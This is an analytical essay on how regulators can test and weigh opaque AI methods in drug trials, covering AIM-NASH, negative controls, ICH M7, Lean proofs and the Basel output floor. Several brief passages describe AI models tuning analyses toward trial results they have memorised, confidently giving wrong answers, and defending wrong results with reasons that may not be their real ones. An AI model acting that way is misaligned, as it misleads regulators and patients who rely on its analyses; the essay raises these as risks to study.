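Consistency still matters to a trial, because random misreading makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose 30% of patients on a drug truly improve and 15% on placebo, and a reader judges 85% of patients in each group correctly, whether or not they improved. The reader will report improvement in 36% and 25.5%, so the difference shrinks from 15 points to 10.5. The trial would need about two and a half times as many patients to detect the drug's effect as reliably as it would with perfect readings.

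In general, let s be the share of real improvements that a reader recognises and f the share of other patients whom the reader wrongly counts as improved. If both are the same in the two groups, then on average:

reported difference = (s − f) × true difference

Because s − f cannot exceed 1, misreading of this kind never makes a difference larger on average. Random misreading by the software therefore can't explain why it found a larger benefit in WAYFIND than the pathologists did. Either the software read the slides more accurately, or it responded to something else that the drugs changed, or the larger benefit arose by chance. Agreement with a panel is evidence about the first explanation but provides little evidence about the second.

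PathAI also ran AIM-NASH without a pathologist on slides from finished trials. In FALCON 1, a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, only the software's readings showed a statistically significant benefit. In an early trial of resmetirom, the readings from the software and from two human readers all showed one. In a trial of semaglutide, the software's readings showed a clearer dose-response relation but smaller effects at the lower doses. EMA was reassured that results moved in both directions, which makes a general bias in favour of drugs less likely. But because nobody knows the true effects in these trials, the reanalyses can't establish which reader is right, only how much the results depend on the choice of reader.

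The program's measurements can also be checked against patient outcomes, which don't depend on pathologists' scores. The paper on the program's development, *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, reports that its continuous measurements strongly predicted how long patients with stage 3 fibrosis would survive without their disease progressing (p < 0.0001). The evidence was weaker for stage 4 (p = 0.03). The measurements therefore capture something important about the disease, but this doesn't prove that a patient whose score improves on a drug will live longer, because a drug could change how a slide looks without changing the course of the illness.

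### The right to reject a score

European regulators adopted their opinion on AIM-NASH in February 2025, and EMA described it as the first it had issued on an AI-based method. Sponsors may use the program to help a single central pathologist decide who can enter a MASH trial and whether patients have improved. In many trials, that pathologist and the software would replace a panel of three. The opinion covers only the locked version that PathAI tested, on slides from one model of scanner.

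FDA (2025) announced in December that AIM-NASH was the first AI drug development tool it had qualified. It reports only that pathologists using the software agreed with an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. Both agencies require a pathologist to review each slide and accept or reject the scores, and FDA holds the pathologist fully responsible for the final interpretation.

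Pathologists have only a limited right to reject the software's score. In the workflow that EMA considered acceptable, a pathologist who is within one point of the software's score accepts it. If they differ by two points, a second pathologist reviews the slide, and if the two pathologists can't agree, the first pathologist's score is final. Pathologists can also reject a slide because the sample is poor or shows another disease. In the main test, they differed from the software by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in fewer than 2%.

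Many trials count a patient as improved if fibrosis falls by a single stage. Under the two-point rule, the software's score can therefore determine whether a patient counts as a success even when the pathologist would have chosen a different stage. Two pathologists who use the program agree almost perfectly, partly because both are approving the same score, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm that score.

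A trial's protocol can set its own procedure for rejected slides. EMA advises sponsors to plan a sensitivity analysis of these slides, to see whether the drug's measured effect depends on whether the software's scores or the human ones are used. A sponsor could learn more by also having pathologists who haven't seen the software's scores read a random sample of all the slides.

### Simulated trials

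Researchers who simulate a trial know the true effect because they chose it, as in the simulations of hospital prices and prognostic scores. In *Machine learning detects hidden treatment response patterns*, Auger and Scott (2024) created 1,000 imaginary patients and a drug that worked in only 43.7% of them. Whether it worked depended on a combination of three characteristics. When treated, the patients who could respond improved by 10 points on average and the others by zero.

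The transparent analysis, an ordinary comparison of the groups, estimated an average benefit of 4.2 points (95% interval 3.6 to 4.8), close to the true average of about 4.4, but it could not identify which patients benefited. Auger and Scott used XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, to predict this. Its predictions were 92.5% accurate when compared with the trial's recorded outcomes and 97.8% accurate when compared with the truth. The recorded outcomes included random variation, so comparing against them understated the model's accuracy. With real patients, only the 92.5% figure would be available.

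Accuracy fell to 69.4% when Auger and Scott left out a single variable. Investigators in a real trial can't be sure they have measured everything that matters, so they can't use the higher figure to predict how the model would perform on their patients. The simulation also suited the model. The true rule consisted of cut-offs, such as a value above 95, which decision trees are designed to find. Patients who didn't respond to the drug had no average improvement, whereas real patients often get better for other reasons.

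Any developer can choose a simulated world in which its method does well. A regulator could reduce this problem by designing the simulations itself after the developer has frozen the model. It could also start from real records, for example by taking the placebo group from an old blood-pressure trial, picking half of the patients at random and subtracting 3 millimetres of mercury from their final readings. A sound method should find a benefit of about 3 millimetres, with an average error close to zero over many repetitions. The data keep the gaps and quirks of real records, but the benefit is still artificial. If a real drug works through a pattern that nobody thought to add, this test won't show whether the method can handle it.

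### Negative controls

A negative control is a question whose answer must be "no effect". If a method finds an effect anyway, something other than the treatment is producing it. In 2006, Lisa Jackson and colleagues used one to examine the apparent benefit of flu vaccination in older Americans. Before the flu season began, when the vaccine could not yet have been protecting anyone from flu, vaccinated people had a 61% lower risk of death than unvaccinated people. People who got vaccinated were evidently healthier to begin with, so analyses that found fewer deaths among them during the season had probably overstated the vaccine's benefit.

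Analysts can test a method this way without understanding it. They can run a frozen network on an outcome that the drug cannot influence, such as broken bones in a trial of an antihistamine, or on outcomes recorded before treatment. They can also run it on data from a randomised trial after reshuffling the treatment labels.

The remaining worry about WAYFIND is that the software responded to something other than scarring. A negative control could also test this. Some drugs reduce liver fat quickly, while scars take much longer to shrink. If researchers had biopsies from a few weeks into treatment with such a drug, software that measures scarring should find almost no difference between the drug and placebo groups. A large difference would suggest that the software was partly measuring fat. Biopsies are unpleasant and carry some risk, so researchers would have to rely mostly on stored slides,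 and suitable ones may not exist.

Passing a negative control rules out only the biases that would have affected that control. Healthier people's lower death rate before the flu season reveals one kind of bias, but other biases may begin only with the season. A method whose result is always "no effect" would also pass every negative control. Analysts therefore also need positive controls, such as drugs with large effects already established in trials.

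### Re-creating finished trials

When doctors and patients choose the treatments, analysts can test a method against randomised trials of the same drugs. They apply a trial's entry criteria to health records, compare the patients who received each treatment, and check whether the result matches the trial's. In the largest such project, RCT-DUPLICATE, Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues used US insurance claims to imitate 32 trials, and reported the results in 2023.

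The correlation between the effects in the records and those in the trials was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the researchers could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. They made this division after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation. In a 2024 analysis, members of the project found that three differences in design explained most of the variation. Some treatments started in hospital, where claims data do not record them. Some trials made patients stop their existing medicines at the start, which doctors rarely do in practice. Some drugs act slowly, and many patients in ordinary care stop taking them early.

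These were tests of standard, transparent methods. Researchers could run an opaque method on the same records and compare its errors with those of the standard methods. The comparison would be the nearest thing to a track record for estimating treatment effects. The results would need careful interpretation, because many of the gaps in RCT-DUPLICATE arose when the analysis of the records and the trial estimated different effects, and a better estimator would not close those gaps.

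Trials are also an imperfect reference, since each gives only an estimate. Suppose a drug works and two identical studies each have an 80% chance of finding a significant benefit. Their results will match on significance only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Chance could therefore explain much of the disagreement in RCT-DUPLICATE, where the results from records and trials matched on significance in 75% of cases. With only 32 trials, it would also be hard to tell which of two methods was slightly better.

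Language models are harder to test against well-known trials because the medical literature in their training data may include the results. A model could then choose exclusions and adjustments that move its estimates towards those results. Researchers could guard against this by using trials with unpublished results and recording the model's estimates before the results come out. Such a test would take years to cover as many trials as RCT-DUPLICATE did.

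### Testing on data that did not exist before

The European Medicines Agency has a similar concern about ordinary test sets. In the reflection paper that requires frozen models, it warns that information can leak from test data into a model even when developers keep the two apart. The same patients may appear in two databases without anyone noticing, one sponsor's trials may share design features, and developers may already know roughly how a past trial turned out.

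The agency therefore wants prospective testing of models with high-impact uses, such as those that bear on a pivotal trial's primary endpoint. Before the sponsor uses such a model, it must be tested on data collected after its development, from a setting or population like the one where it will be used. The agency considers this testing especially important for opaque models in late-stage trials.

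Prospective testing protects well against a developer who has tuned a model to old data, knowingly or not. It also shows whether performance has declined because laboratories, scanners or patients have changed. EMA raised that risk with AIM-NASH and noted that managing it is still an unsolved problem. PathAI tested the program on slides that were not used in training but came from earlier trials. The company had applied in 2023, before EMA finished its reflection paper. PathAI plans to keep comparing the program's scores with expert panels' scores as new trials use it.

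However, new data don't supply a better reference. Pathologists still have to judge the stage of each new biopsy. For a network that estimates treatment effects, a new trial provides another dataset in which nobody observes the effect. Prospective testing works best for predictions that can later be checked against an observed outcome, such as a patient's blood pressure after twelve weeks on placebo. This is one reason prognostic scores are easier to validate than estimates of benefit.

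A regulator can still learn a good deal by combining the tests, because they have different weaknesses. If a frozen method recovers benefits artificially added to real records, finds no effect in negative controls and agrees with unpublished trials about as closely as trials agree with each other, the three tests together would miss few plausible faults. But this evidence covers only the kinds of drugs and patients in the tests. Reviewers can often work out whether a new case breaks one of a transparent method's assumptions, but with an opaque method they have to guess whether the test results still apply.

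### Proofs that a computer can check

Some results can be judged without a track record because anyone can check them directly. In November 2026, Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones on problems without special structure. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports that the company's research system, which ran on an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

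Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, believed the proof when it came out, although he did not yet understand it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) gives two reasons: human experts had already gone through the proof and understood it, and it had a certificate from Lean.

In the proof assistant Lean, a person or an AI writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a component called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. One invalid step makes the check fail, however convincing it looks to a reader. The check does not depend on who or what found the proof, so a proof found by an opaque method can be verified without knowing how the method works.

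A formal certificate can show that a proof is correct before anyone understands it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that this proof had a Lean certificate, although apparently no human had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Only some of the 372 results had certificates, and for the rest mathematicians would have to follow the argument or wait for a certificate. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models the following month to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading that proof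 at one line a second, without sleeping, would take about 200 days.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, since Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Swayne reports that Physical Superintelligence therefore formalised the original conjecture as well as its own theorem. A statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so experts can read it. This check is much like a regulator checking the estimand before looking at the estimate.

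Data analysis mostly has no equivalent of the kernel that checks a formal proof. A theorem follows from its axioms whatever happens in the world, but whether an estimate of a drug's benefit is correct depends on facts that a computer cannot establish by examining the code and the data. These include why patients dropped out, whether a biopsy reading reflects real scarring, and whether doctors gave the drug to healthier people.

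Failed attempts also matter in data analysis, but not in mathematics. A proof is valid even if the AI tried 10,000 approaches before finding it, but the smallest p-value from 10,000 analyses means almost nothing, even if every line of the reported analysis is correct.

A third party can still check parts of an analysis by rerunning the code, confirming the arithmetic and verifying that the analyst followed the plan. Mathematicians could also use Lean to certify a statistical guarantee, for example that reshuffling the treatment labels limits false positives to 5% no matter which frozen network produces the estimates. But that theorem would assume that the trial assigned patients at random, which the regulator would have to check in the trial's records.

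## How much weight existing rules let an opaque method carry

Indirect tests usually leave some doubt about an opaque method, so a regulator that wants to use one must decide how much a decision may depend on it. The FDA proposes to require more evidence for a model when more depends on it. Under an international guideline on impurities in drugs, two computer programs can clear a chemical without a laboratory test only if neither finds a problem. Banking supervisors let a bank use its own model to lower the capital it must hold, but only down to a fixed limit.

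### More evidence for models with more influence

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The sponsor first states the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role. The sponsor then rates the model's risk by combining two factors: model influence, which is how much the model contributes relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how serious the harm from a wrong decision would be, allowing for how likely that harm is. The consequence rating does not depend on how the sponsor uses the model, so giving the model a minor role does not lower it.

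FDA illustrates this with two invented examples. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and participants in earlier trials all stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor wants to use an AI model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send low-risk participants home. The model's influence is high because it alone would decide who stays. The consequence is also high because someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction where nobody can treat it properly. FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

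In the second example, an AI system uses images to check the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. The wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch before release. FDA therefore rates the model's influence as low and its risk as medium.

The risk rating determines how much the sponsor has to show. For some low-risk models, FDA may ask for minimal information. For high-risk models, it may ask for full details of the model's structure, training data and performance, and of how the developers kept the test data separate. It also expects high-risk models to meet stricter performance thresholds. If a person will review the model's output, the sponsor should test the person and the model together.

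If this evidence falls short, the sponsor can test the model more rigorously, add training data, introduce safeguards, change the modelling approach or give up that use of the model. The sponsor can also add other kinds of evidence so that less depends on the model. FDA's draft does not say what should happen if the model and the other evidence disagree, though in the vial example the model's low influence rating suggests that the sample measurements should determine whether a batch is released.

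This omission matters because a model that seems to have little influence may still decide the disputed cases. Suppose 20 vials in a batch of 10,000 are underfilled. If the manufacturer measures 50 at random, it has only about a 10% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.998⁵⁰). Sampling would catch a machine that underfilled every vial, but the manufacturer depends almost entirely on the AI to catch scattered faults.

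A sponsor could similarly describe a neural network's analysis of a trial as low-influence because a planned regression accompanies it. If the sponsor then asked FDA to follow the network when their results conflict, approval would depend on the network. FDA could prevent this by asking sponsors to state in advance what they will do if the methods disagree, and by rating influence on that basis.

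FDA does not appear to have finalized the guidance, which its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described as a draft in mid-2026. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency's drug centre added a document on software assurance for AI systems to its plans for the year in July. Later that month, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the departure of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had made the pace of FDA's AI work uncertain. Under an executive order, US agencies have written "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" since late 2026, but FDA (2026) states that its existing guidance documents remain in effect as written.

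### Two programs that must agree

Drugs can contain traces of other chemicals left over from manufacturing or formed as the drug breaks down. Some of these impurities react with DNA and cause mutations that can lead to cancer. The standard check is the Ames test, in which a laboratory exposes bacteria to the chemical and looks for mutations. But companies often cannot isolate or make enough of an impurity to test, according to *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* (Honma, 2025). Since 2014, an ICH guideline called M7 has let them predict the test result by computer instead. Honma describes M7 as the first international guideline to formally accept such predictions as alternatives to biological tests when assessing risks to human health.

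The current edition, EMA's *ICH M7(R2) Guideline on assessment and control of DNA reactive (mutagenic) impurities* (2023), calls for predictions from two kinds of program. One applies rules written by experts, such as a list of chemical structures known to damage DNA. The other uses statistical patterns drawn from a large set of past Ames results. If neither program finds a warning sign, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without testing it.

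If either program gives a warning, an expert can review the predictions and may dismiss the warning with good reason. If the warning stands, the company has to limit the impurity or run an Ames test. The usual limit for long-term treatment is 1.5 micrograms a day, which corresponds to a theoretical extra cancer risk of less than 1 in 100,000 over a lifetime. A properly conducted test that finds no mutations overrides any concern based on the chemical's structure. If the test does find mutations, the company has to control the impurity or investigate further.

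Agreement between the programs is not always enough. EMA's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers on assessment and control* (2023) explains that a company could consider laboratory tests even after two negative predictions if patients will take more than 1 milligram of an impurity a day over a long period. A company also needs further evidence if the chemical is outside a program's domain, meaning it is too unlike the chemicals the program was built on for a reliable prediction.

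The 2025 paper *Reimagining drug regulation in the age of AI* presents M7 as a template for regulating AI in drug development more widely. It says M7's predictions are credible because they combine two models with a defined domain and expert judgement. But the statistical programs used under M7 are less opaque than many neural networks. Their developers should disclose the algorithm, and regulators ask whether they have enough information to judge if a prediction makes chemical sense. A developer could not meet those conditions just by showing that a black box predicts well.

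### How experts resolve a conflict

Reviewers try to find out whether each program has assessed the part of the molecule that might be dangerous. Foster, Fowkes and colleagues (2020) work for Lhasa Limited, which makes both Derek, a rule-based program, and Sarah, a statistical one. Their paper, *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions*, describes several conflicts between the two.

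For one chemical, Derek warned about a group of atoms that can release formaldehyde, which reacts with DNA. Sarah predicted no mutations with 58% confidence, a score at which the developers expect about 75% accuracy. But none of the chemicals in Sarah's training data contained that group, so its prediction was no evidence that the group was safe. The reviewers kept the warning, and the Ames result was positive.

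For another chemical, Sarah gave a warning and Derek did not. The reviewers looked at the similar chemicals on which Sarah's prediction was based. Some caused mutations, but only because of groups of atoms that the new chemical lacked, and the most similar one did not cause mutations. The reviewers dismissed the warning, and the Ames result was negative.

Reviewers can also dismiss a warning from the rule-based program. Derek flagged a third chemical because the body might turn it into a compound that damages DNA. Sarah's training data included two close relatives of that compound, and neither had caused mutations. The reviewers accepted Sarah's negative prediction, and the Ames result was again negative.

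These reviews came from an exercise with 20 chemicals chosen because they were likely to be difficult for the programs. Of the 17 chemicals that the Ames test could properly assess, a rule that counted any warning as positive classified 5 correctly, while the experts classified 11 correctly. The experts reduced false alarms from six to three and missed mutagens (chemicals that cause mutations) from three to two. The cases show how expert review works, but 17 chemicals are too few to measure how much it helps.

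In all three conflicts, the reviewers could see which past chemicals had influenced the statistical program. If a neural network had given them only a probability, they could not have told whether it had missed the dangerous group or had good evidence that the group was harmless. Expert review under M7 therefore provides little support for letting a fully opaque method override a transparent one.

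### How often the programs conflict

*Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* (Amberg, Andaya and colleagues, 2018) has the best data on conflicts. Drug companies ran the two programs on 15,886 chemicals for which they already had Ames results. Most of these results were private, so the developers had generally not used them to build the programs. Both programs gave a clear answer for 10,083 of the chemicals.

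| Rule-based program | Statistical program | Chemicals | Share that were mutagenic in the Ames test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Warning | 1,253 | 59.7% |
| Warning | No warning | 499 | 37.5% |
| No warning | Warning | 353 | 24.7% |
| No warning | No warning | 7,978 | 8.1% |

The programs gave conflicting answers for 852 chemicals, or 8.4%. Foster and colleagues report more disagreement. In several datasets, Derek and Sarah gave the same answer for only 70% to 85% of the chemicals. In the companies' data, missing answers were more common than conflicts. For more than a third of all the chemicals, at least one program gave no answer because the evidence was inconclusive or the chemical was outside its domain.

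In the 852 conflicts, the program that gave no warning was right about 68% of the time. M7 nevertheless treats the chemical as a possible mutagen until an expert or a test shows otherwise. Based on the percentages in the table, this default would catch about 274 mutagens and lead to unnecessary action on about 578 harmless chemicals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a mutagen than to test or limit a harmless chemical.

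In the same data, the rule-based program alone would have caught about 935 mutagens. Letting the statistical program add warnings, but not cancel any, would have caught 87 more and produced 266 more false alarms, about three for each extra mutagen. If the statistical program could instead have canceled the rule-based program's warnings, it would have cleared 499 chemicals, of which about 187 were mutagenic.

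The programs wrongly agreed that about 646 mutagens were non-mutagenic. That is 39% of the mutagens in the table, and more than twice as many as the programs disagreed about. Amberg and colleagues note that the 8.1% error rate among chemicals with two negative predictions is similar to the rate at which repeated Ames tests give conflicting results, so some of the apparent misses may be laboratory errors. The programs may also miss the same mutagens because developers often build such programs from the same public data.

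Regulators accepted computer predictions of whether a chemical is a mutagen when the programs were weaker than they are now. According to Honma, some programs in 2014 caught fewer than half of the mutagens among new kinds of chemicals, whereas many now have an average accuracy of about 85%. The small amounts of chemical involved limit the harm from a mistake, and a laboratory can often check a disputed prediction.

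FDA experts rarely overturned clear predictions. Amberg and colleagues report on 519 impurities that the agency analysed in 2016 and 2017. The experts changed 4.2% of the positive predictions to negative and 2.1% of the negative ones to positive. They resolved most of the inconclusive predictions, changing 61% to negative and 11% to positive. These figures don't measure how often the experts were right.

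### A limit on what a bank's model can save

Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital, money from shareholders that absorbs losses. The riskier a bank's loans and investments, the more capital it needs. Supervisors publish a standard formula for the amount but let some banks use internal models instead. These are mostly ordinary statistical models, so the difficulty outsiders have in checking them comes mainly from banks keeping them private and making many choices in building them.

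In December 2017, the Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and supervisors, agreed on an output floor. According to Shearman & Sterling's *Basel III Finally Finalized*, a bank that uses internal models may not reduce its requirement below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives:

requirement = the larger of (model figure) and (0.725 × formula figure)

Suppose the formula gives €100 million and the bank's model gives €60 million. The floor is €72.5 million, so the bank needs €12.5 million more than its model's figure. If the model had given €80 million, the requirement would be €80 million. The model can therefore lower the requirement by up to 27.5% but can raise it without limit. The floor applies to the bank's total, so the model may still go below 72.5% of the formula's figure for a particular loan.

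Supervisors adopted the floor even though internal models should measure risk better than the formula, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee. They did so because banks have an incentive to produce low figures, and because some types of loan default so rarely that nobody can model them reliably. Banks' estimates also varied in ways that differences in risk did not justify, which makes banks hard to compare and "undermines confidence in capital ratios".

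The committee had measured this variation in 2013 by comparing how 32 large banks rated the same borrowers. The differences could move some banks' capital ratios (capital as a share of risk-weighted assets) by as much as two percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%, though most banks were within one point. Banks that give the same borrower very different risk estimates cannot all be accurate, but the ratings alone could not show which bank was right.

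A floor corrects only the lowest estimates. If two banks hold identical loans and their models give 75 and 100, the floor changes neither figure. The floor's level is also a compromise. Disagreement about it delayed the whole package by a year, and the result was in the middle of the 70% to 75% range the market expected, according to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*.

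The rule sets the requirement too high for banks whose low figures are correct. If the true risk in the example justifies €60 million, the excess is €12.5 million. The floor can also encourage banks to take more risk. Suppose two loans each add €8,000 to the formula figure, while the model gives €2,000 for the safer one and €7,000 for the riskier one. As long as the floor applies, either loan adds €5,800 to the requirement (0.725 × 8,000), so the bank has a reason to choose the riskier loan if it pays more interest.

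Shearman & Sterling reported that the floor was expected to determine the capital requirement for 20% of banks, many of them in Europe. *Basel III reforms expected to lift large bank capital requirements by 2.1%* gives a later estimate for the final reforms as a whole, based on 84 large banks at the end of 2024. The floor accounts for only part of that 2.1% increase.

The committee cannot make binding rules, so the floor takes effect only where national or EU authorities adopt it. The EU introduced the floor at 50% in January 2025 and is due to raise it each year until it reaches 72.5% in 2030. In 2026 it is 55%, so the bank in the example could still use its €60 million figure. The bank would first be affected in 2028, when the floor reaches 65%. In January 2025, the UK's regulator postponed its version until January 2027.

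In 2023, US regulators proposed a version that would also have stopped large banks from using internal models for credit risk, and in 2024 they said they would revise it. A 2010 US law already requires the largest banks to meet the higher of two requirements, one from their own models and one from the country's standard formula. Grant Thornton's *The tower of Basel III* finds that such national differences have become substantial, so international banks have to comply with several versions of the rules.

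### Rules that let an opaque method only add caution

The 2010 US law is one-sided, because the model can make the requirement stricter than the formula does but not less strict. M7 treats the statistical program in nearly the same way. A warning from that program counts, but the lack of one cannot cancel a warning from the other program.

In drug approval, a one-sided rule would let a neural network's result block a drug that the planned regression supports, but not secure approval for one that the regression rejects. This is attractive when the sponsor chooses the network, because the sponsor would gain nothing by finding a favourable opaque analysis. Under this rule, the software's favourable reading of the biopsies in WAYFIND could not have made the trial a success.

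The losses from a one-sided rule depend on how many of the drugs work. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the opaque method is right about 95% of drugs and the transparent one about 85%, and that their errors are independent. The table shows how many of 10,000 candidate drugs the rule would affect. The middle columns compare the rule with using the transparent method alone, and the last two count the drugs that only the opaque method would have approved.

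| Share of drugs that work | Effective drugs blocked | Ineffective drugs blocked | Effective drugs not rescued | Ineffective drugs not rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 | 1,283 | 143 | 383 |
| 50% | 213 | 713 | 713 | 213 |

If one drug in ten works, the rule performs well. It blocks 1,283 ineffective drugs and only 43 effective ones, and the drugs it fails to rescue are mostly ineffective. If half of the drugs work, rescuing none of them loses 713 effective drugs to keep out 213 ineffective ones. A one-sided rule is therefore easier to defend for early, speculative drugs than for drugs already backed by strong evidence.

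The effect of a one-sided rule also depends on what happens by default. In FDA's example of the dangerous reaction, every participant already stays in hospital, so the AI cannot add any caution and the rule would ban it. Suppose the model would send 700 of 1,000 participants home and would be wrong about one of them. The ban would protect that person but needlessly keep the other 699 in hospital for a day. If participants normally went home, the same rule would let the same model keep the high-risk ones in hospital.

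When a disease has no good treatment, it may be unclear whether approving or refusing a drug is the more cautious decision. Refusal protects patients from a drug that may be useless or harmful, but it also denies them one that might help. A regulator that treats refusal as the safe choice has already decided that the risk of approving a bad drug matters more than the risk of withholding a good one.

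A one-sided rule also requires opaque methods to be specified in advance. Otherwise a critic could keep adding them until one gave an unfavorable result, which is as unfair as a sponsor adding methods until one gives a favorable result. Sponsors would also have little reason to pay for opaque analyses that could only harm their case, so the regulator would probably have to run them itself.

A regulator could choose a rule between the two extremes that lets the opaque method raise or lower the result by a limited amount. The workflow for AIM-NASH does something similar, since the software's score replaces the pathologist's only if the two differ by no more than one point. But a limit like this works better for quantities than for yes-or-no decisions. In the blood-pressure trial, the regression estimated a benefit of 2 millimetres and the network-adjusted analysis estimated 3. A rule that let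 the network change the regression's estimate by at most a quarter would give 2.5, but the regulator would still have to decide whether the evidence of any benefit was strong enough.

M7 is designed for yes-or-no questions, but it relies on a laboratory test that can often settle a conflict within weeks. The closest equivalent test of a drug's benefit is a new trial, which takes years. A regulator that adopted M7's approach without such a test would often have to fall back on its default decision, so it would need to choose that default with particular care.

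| | FDA's draft guidance | ICH M7 | Basel output floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which method wins a conflict | FDA does not say | The one that gives a warning, unless an expert finds good reason to dismiss it or an Ames test overrules it | The model, unless its figure is below 72.5% of the formula's |
| Who bears the burden of proof | The sponsor, who must show that the model is credible enough for its role | The company, if it wants to dismiss a warning | The bank, which needs permission to use a model and cannot go below the floor whatever it proves |
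| How far the opaque method can move the result | All the way, if the evidence for the model matches its risk | It can add a warning by itself but cannot remove one by itself | Up without limit, and down by at most 27.5% |

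## Whether stronger AI weakens or strengthens the case for transparency

Under M7's default, which dates from 2014, a safe result from one program cannot cancel a warning from another. AI is much stronger now, which could justify relaxing such defaults. But a better AI's remaining errors may also be harder to find.

### The widening accuracy gap

The case for relaxing the default starts with how often the opaque method is right when the two methods disagree. If the transparent method is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, an opaque method that improves from 95% to 99% accuracy goes from being right in 77% of their disagreements to being right in about 95%. A decider who wanted to minimise harm should then follow the opaque method even if wrongly following it were 17 times as harmful as wrongly following the transparent one.

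The table shows how often the opaque method would be right in a dispute at three levels of accuracy. The last two columns assume that one candidate drug in ten works.

| Accuracy of the opaque method | Any dispute, on average | When it favours approval | When it opposes approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 61% | 15% | 93% |
| 95% | 77% | 27% | 97% |
| 99% | 95% | 66% | 99% |

Even a method that is right 99% of the time would be wrong in a third of the disputes in which it favoured a speculative drug, though that is down from nearly three quarters at 95% accuracy.

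Much of the public support for legible AI also rests on the assumption that legibility does not reduce accuracy. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 people in the US to choose between equally accurate systems. 87% could imagine preferring one that reasons as a thoughtful person would and explains itself truthfully, and a clear majority did prefer it for decisions such as bail and the allocation of medical care. They did not ask how many extra mistakes participants would accept to have such a system.

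AI is also overtaking experts at some of the judgement that research requires. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended machine learning problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same one for every model, wrote and ran the code. The researchers recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as those attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The best models' efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

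If a model chooses experiments better than specialists do, a regulator that accepts only steps a specialist can follow may reject the model's best work. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that could be scored quickly and reliably, whereas the score for a drug's true effect is always hidden. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, although four problems are too few to rule out chance.

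The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The strongest experts first measured how much the results of identical runs varied, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. A regulator with two conflicting analyses of a trial needs this skill, so the 2.3 figure can't replace the 99% in the table. Someone would have to measure accuracy on disputes about treatment effects, and only indirect tests of that exist.

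### Errors that are harder to catch

People who would strengthen the default point out that the ability to check AI's work is not growing as fast as the work itself. *Outrunning your headlights*, a forum post by a bioinformatics researcher, describes using coding agents to run statistical methods the researcher had never studied. Building an analysis used to make people learn what it did and what to expect from it. After several rounds with an agent, the researcher could no longer say whether a result was surprising. This is one person's impression, but the same thing could happen to a regulator's reviewers, who can spot an implausible estimate only if they know roughly what a plausible one looks like.

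A widely used model also concentrates errors. Suppose a regulator decides 100 applications a year and 1% of the analyses are wrong. If sponsors use unrelated methods, about one analysis a year will be wrong on average, and five or more will be wrong in only about one year in 300. If they all use one model that makes errors on a particular class of drugs, ten analyses might be wrong in the same year, once a decade. The average is the same, but in the bad year the regulator misjudges a whole class of medicines. A second sponsor using the same model would also appear to confirm the first one's mistake.

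A capable model may also guess when it should decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual knowledge. Yet on 59% of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra could not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none.

That rate matters to anyone relying on the answers. If a model answers 75% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, about one in six of its definite answers is wrong. If another model answers only 60% correctly but guesses wrongly on just 4% of the rest, fewer than 3% of its definite answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which describes the test, gives a rate of 4% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, so a strong model doesn't have to guess as often as the first model in this example.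 The test covers factual recall and not data analysis, but it suggests that a regulator should ask what a model does when it can't answer correctly, as well as how often it is right.

A more capable model could also be better at defending a wrong result. How serious this problem is depends partly on whether the reasons a model gives are its real ones. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues on grounds of accountability that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

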